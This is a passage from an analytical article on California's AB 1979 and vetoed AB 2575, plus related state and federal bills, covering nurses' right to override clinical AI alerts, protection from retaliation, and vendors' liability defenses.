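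AB 1979 also bars hospitals from using AI to perform independently any clinical function that the law reserves for licensed professionals, or to direct unlicensed staff in performing one. Automatic calls to a rapid response team are probably still allowed, since the team decides what to do when it arrives. Software that started a drug by itself would be much harder to defend. An alert can presumably send a care assistant to a patient who is climbing out of bed, but it couldn't direct the assistant to do something that only a nurse may do.

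It is unclear whether the prohibitions will affect any system now in use. World Journal's *加州新法 禁AI獨立執行醫療任務 須確保由專業人員判斷決策*, which relays a Mercury News report, says neither Bonta's spokesman nor the nurses' association gave an example of a current system the law would ban. It also reports that the California Medical Association opposed earlier versions as too broad, then became neutral after Bonta narrowed the wording. The state's hospital association was also neutral.

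The law's main weakness is enforcement. Violations by physicians fall under the state's medical boards. Licensing boards can also ask a court for an injunction, but only to the extent that a violation amounts to practicing without a license. A hospital that pressures nurses to obey alerts isn't obviously doing that. The law preserves the other powers that boards and enforcement agencies already have, but it names no agency to penalize a hospital that fails to take reasonable steps. It also gives nurses no complaint procedure and doesn't prohibit hospitals from punishing them.

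### What AB 2575 would have added

The final text in GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026) would have barred employers from retaliating or discriminating against a worker providing direct patient care "based solely on the worker's override of, or reliance on" a system's output. This protection would have applied only when the worker was using professional judgment within her scope of practice. It would have protected both a nurse who refused a wrong recommendation and one who followed it.

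| | AB 1979 (signed) | AB 2575 (vetoed) |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable steps so that licensed staff can use independent judgment | Don't punish a worker solely for overriding or relying on a system |
| Who is bound | Health facilities, clinics, physicians' offices and group practices | Employers; in lawsuits over harm, also those who developed, modified, selected or deployed the system |
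| Who enforces it | Mainly professional licensing boards | The state's Labor Commissioner, and courts in lawsuits over harm |
| What the worker could do | No complaint procedure | File a complaint with the Labor Commissioner |
| What lawmakers removed | The bans on AI that replaces judgment and on decisions based solely on a system's output | The ban on AI that replaces judgment, and duties to tell staff about the systems |

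The Labor Commissioner could have investigated, ordered temporary relief, issued citations and sued the employer. Temporary relief matters to a nurse who has lost her shifts, because an investigation can take months.

AB 2575 also lost its rules on information. The April version would have required hospitals to notify staff at least 90 days before introducing a system and to tell them they could override it. The June version, California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2575* (2026), replaced these notices with a list of systems, available on request, that summarized each one's purpose, limits and performance. The final version included neither the notices nor the list. Another law that Newsom signed, SB 503, partly fills this gap. Holland & Knight report that from January 2027 developers must give hospitals documentation on a system's training data, performance and foreseeable risks, but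 the firm mentions no duty for hospitals to pass it on to the nurses who receive the alerts.

LegiScan's *CA AB2575* (2026) records that the Senate refused to pass even the reduced bill on August 28, when 18 of the 40 senators voted for it and 10 against. The senators agreed to reconsider, and both houses approved an amended version three days later.

### The argument over retaliation and peer review

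Supporters argued that nurses could be blamed whatever they did. Ortega wrote in the committee's analysis that employers press health workers to defer to systems that may be opaque or wrong, and that these workers risk professional and legal blame when a recommendation they followed turns out badly. Sandy Reding, president of the California Nurses Association, said in National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills* that corporations want machines to overrule nurses "and they want us to stay quiet about it".

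A coalition of hospitals, physicians, health plans and life science companies opposed the bill. Its letter to the Senate, California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), argued that health workers would get "unrestrained authority" to override a system without review or supervision, and could ignore information that might save a patient's life. It also argued that a hospital could be liable for responding to a bad override with discipline or peer review (an assessment by colleagues of how a clinician treated a patient). The coalition objected to the bill's cost as well, which it said would fall most heavily on hospitals that serve poor patients.

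The coalition wrote on August 18, before three more rounds of amendments. Its complaint about disclosure paperwork doesn't apply to the final text, which required none. Its objection about review is more serious, because some overrides harm patients and a hospital has to be able to identify them. The final text preserved a worker's duties to meet the standard of care, use independent judgment and follow the employer's written policies. It also let the Labor Commissioner consider evidence that the employer had acted for another reason, such as a breach of one of these duties.

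California Hospital Association's *AB 2575*, the association's later summary of the bill, is misleading when it describes the bill as prohibiting adverse action against the worker "even when a patient is harmed". Harm alone would not have made an override punishable, but a hospital could still have disciplined a worker for careless treatment. For example, if a nurse dismissed an alert without examining the patient, who then died, her hospital could have disciplined her for not examining him.

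A harder case is a nurse who examines the patient carefully but reaches the wrong conclusion. The hospital might say she failed to meet the standard of care, while she might say she had only disagreed with the software. The bill also didn't define retaliation. If a hospital opened a review only because a nurse had overridden an alert, she might claim that the review itself was retaliation. A hospital could reduce that risk by routinely reviewing a sample of both overridden and accepted alerts. This would also produce better information, since accepted alerts can be wrong too.

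Neither the union's press release nor the coalition's letter describes a nurse who was punished for an override or a patient who was harmed by one. The surveys of nurses are evidence that some are afraid to override, which can affect patients even if hospitals rarely punish anyone. But they don't show how often the Labor Commissioner would have had a case to investigate.

### The governor's reasons

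According to Holland & Knight, Newsom vetoed the bill because he considered the "solely based on" standard impractical and thought the Labor Commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge clinical standards of care. He also praised the bill's goals and urged the legislature to return to the subject.

The word "solely" causes problems because an employer can nearly always find a second reason to discipline somebody, such as late paperwork or an argument with a supervisor. If any genuine second reason defeated the complaint, few nurses would win. If the commissioner instead had to work out how much each reason had mattered, "solely" would be a poor description of the test. The word appears in the June text but not in the committee's April summary of this clause. Ortega may have added it to reassure employers, but the bill still did not become law.

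The drafters tried to address the concern about expertise. Under the final text, the commissioner did not have to decide whether a worker had met the standard of care, and the commissioner's decision would not settle a malpractice case or a licensing matter. This works when the employer's stated reason is plainly false. But in the case of the careful nurse who was wrong, it is hard to judge whether the hospital was sincere without first asking whether a competent nurse could have made the same decision. A future bill could have the commissioner ask the nursing board for an opinion on that question.

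Newsom had vetoed a related bill on workers' rights and health information technology, California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 858* (2022), four years earlier.

Nurses did get some protection from another law he signed. Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, reports that the governor approved limits on using technology to terminate, overrule or surveil workers. One of these laws, SB 947, applies to employers in general. Holland & Knight explain that from July 2027, an employer can't discipline or dismiss someone based on software output alone, and a human has to corroborate the decision with other evidence. A hospital therefore couldn't suspend a nurse just because a program had flagged her for overriding too many alerts. But if a manager read the patients' records and disagreed with her overrides, that might be enough corroboration.

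### When the vendor blames the nurse

The other half of AB 2575 was about lawsuits by patients. California already bars a company from arguing in its defense that its AI caused the harm autonomously. AB 2575 would also have limited the defense that a human should have stopped the AI.

Suppose a patient is bleeding internally after an operation. Software that predicts deterioration gives him a score of 18 out of 100, far below the alert threshold. His nurse notices that he is pale and his pulse is a little fast, but the low score reassures her and she doesn't call a doctor. He suffers brain damage, and his family sues the vendor and the hospital.

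The vendor could argue that even if the score was wrong, a competent nurse would have recognized the bleeding, and that her failure to do so was a *superseding cause*, a later event that breaks the causal link between the first mistake and the injury. If the court agreed, the vendor would owe nothing. AB 2575 would have prohibited both the vendor and the hospital from making this argument, because the clause covered anyone who had selected or deployed the system.

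The nurse could still have received part of the blame. The bill allowed a defendant to raise other defenses, such as causation, foreseeability and other people's fault, and to show that it had taken reasonable precautions, such as clearly warning the hospital about the system's limits. In a hypothetical $1 million verdict, a jury might assign 50% of the fault to the vendor, 30% to the hospital and 20% to the nurse. A successful superseding-cause defense would reduce the vendor's share from $500,000 to nothing. AB 2575 would have ruled out that result, but it would not have prevented the jury from assigning 20% to the nurse. National Nurses United's claim that companies would be unable to "scapegoat" a health worker is therefore too strong.

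Vendors may still lose with this defense despite the veto. Courts generally ask whether the later failure was foreseeable, and a company that sells software to busy wards should expect nurses to rely on it sometimes. A warning about automation bias in the vendor's manual would be good evidence that the vendor had foreseen the problem. But the family now has to win that argument in court, whereas AB 2575 would have barred the vendor from raising the defense at all.

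The clause also had a gap in the case that matters most for patient monitoring, when the software fails to send an alert. It applied to a failure to override an "output". A displayed score of 18 is an output, but if the software only sends alerts, a vendor could argue that a missing alert was not an output and that the nurse had nothing to override.

It is hard to predict how jurors would divide the fault. They would know what happened to the patient, and the hospital's records might show exactly when the nurse opened the chart and saw the score, but not that she had four other patients at the time. The bill would also have left individual clinicians exposed because its liability section did not apply to malpractice suits against licensed staff who provide direct care.

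### The federal Right to Override Act

Senator Edward Markey, with Senator Richard Blumenthal, introduced a more detailed bill in Congress on October 9, 2025. The U.S. Senate's *Right to Override Act* (2025) would require employers to let health professionals override a system in a timely manner when they judge this appropriate for the patient. Like the April version of AB 2575, it covers tools based on clinical guidelines as well as trained models. It also covers doctors who have admitting privileges at a hospital but are not employed there.

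Employers would have to train staff in how to use each system, when and how to override it, and what its limits are. They would also have to set up a committee with at least as many non-managers as managers, including members of any union that represents the staff. The committee would meet at least every three months, review how the employer's policies were working and suggest improvements. Michigan's committee heard about its sepsis alerts through complaints from nurses, whereas this one would probably have nurses as members. The employer would have to review the committee's suggestions but could reject them, and the bill doesn't give the committee the power to suspend a system.

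The bill would bar employers from sharing *override data*, meaning records of who followed or departed from a system's output, if the data concerned a particular professional or a group small enough for people to guess who was in it. It makes exceptions for informing a patient about a decision and for legal proceedings. This would address nurses' fear that their overrides will appear in a performance review, although the text doesn't make clear whether a manager's own use of the data counts as sharing. Hospitals could still study how well a system performs, but on a night shift with three nurses, almost any figure about overrides identifies someone. A peer reviewer might also be unable to get the records needed to tell a careless override from a good one.

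The federal bill is stronger than AB 2575 on retaliation. It prohibits an employer from acting against a professional "because" of an override that complies with the policy, and it omits the word "solely". For complaints to the Department of Labor, it uses the burden of proof from a law that protects aviation whistleblowers. The worker must show that the override contributed to the punishment. The employer then needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. This avoids the first problem Newsom identified, but a labor agency would still have to assess disputes about medical care.

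The penalties are higher too. The Department of Labor could fine an employer up to $76,987 per violation, or ten times that for repeat violations. The U.S. Senate's *Right to Override Act*, a longer copy of the text on Markey's website, would also let workers sue in federal court. A judge could award a worker lost pay plus $5,000 to $20,000 for each time the employer punished them, and could reinstate them while the case was pending. The bill does not address a vendor's liability to patients.

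The Senate referred the bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions the day it was introduced. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

### A nurse who refuses the protocol

Adam Hart refused to give fluids to a dialysis patient in Nevada, so neither California bill would have applied. Suppose instead that software at a California hospital flags a patient for possible sepsis. The hospital's protocol calls for fluids after every such alert, but the nurse refuses to give them because the patient's kidneys have failed.

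Under AB 2575, much would have depended on how the hospital had written its protocol. The bill preserved the nurse's duty to follow written policies, except for any that required workers to accept a system's output or barred them from overriding it. A rule requiring fluids after every alert would probably have fallen under that exception. But the hospital could easily have required fluids for every patient with suspected sepsis instead, however staff came to suspect it. The nurse would then have been refusing a treatment policy rather than the software, especially if she agreed that the patient might have sepsis.

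| What happens next | Under AB 1979 | Under AB 2575, if Newsom had signed it |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital disciplines her only for overriding the alert | The discipline may be evidence that the hospital doesn't protect judgment, but the law gives her no remedy | She could have complained to the Labor Commissioner, who could have ordered relief |
| The hospital disciplines her for breaking a general sepsis policy | Same | She would have had to show that the policy forced her to accept the software's output, or that it wasn't the real reason |
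| A review finds that she never examined the patient | The law doesn't protect her | The hospital could have disciplined her for poor care |
| She gives in, and the fluids harm the patient | The family could argue that the hospital left her no room for judgment | The hospital could not have punished her solely for relying on the alert, but the family could still have sued her |

In the last case, AB 2575 would also have protected a nurse who followed the software without thinking, as long as the hospital's only complaint was that she relied on it. She would still have had a duty to use independent judgment, so the hospital could have disciplined her for not examining the patient before starting the fluids.

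The patient still needs treatment during the argument, and a complaint to the Labor Commissioner would come weeks too late to help. AB 1979 could help more then if hospitals interpret "reasonable steps" to include a physician who must answer the nurse's call within a few minutes and can authorize a different treatment.
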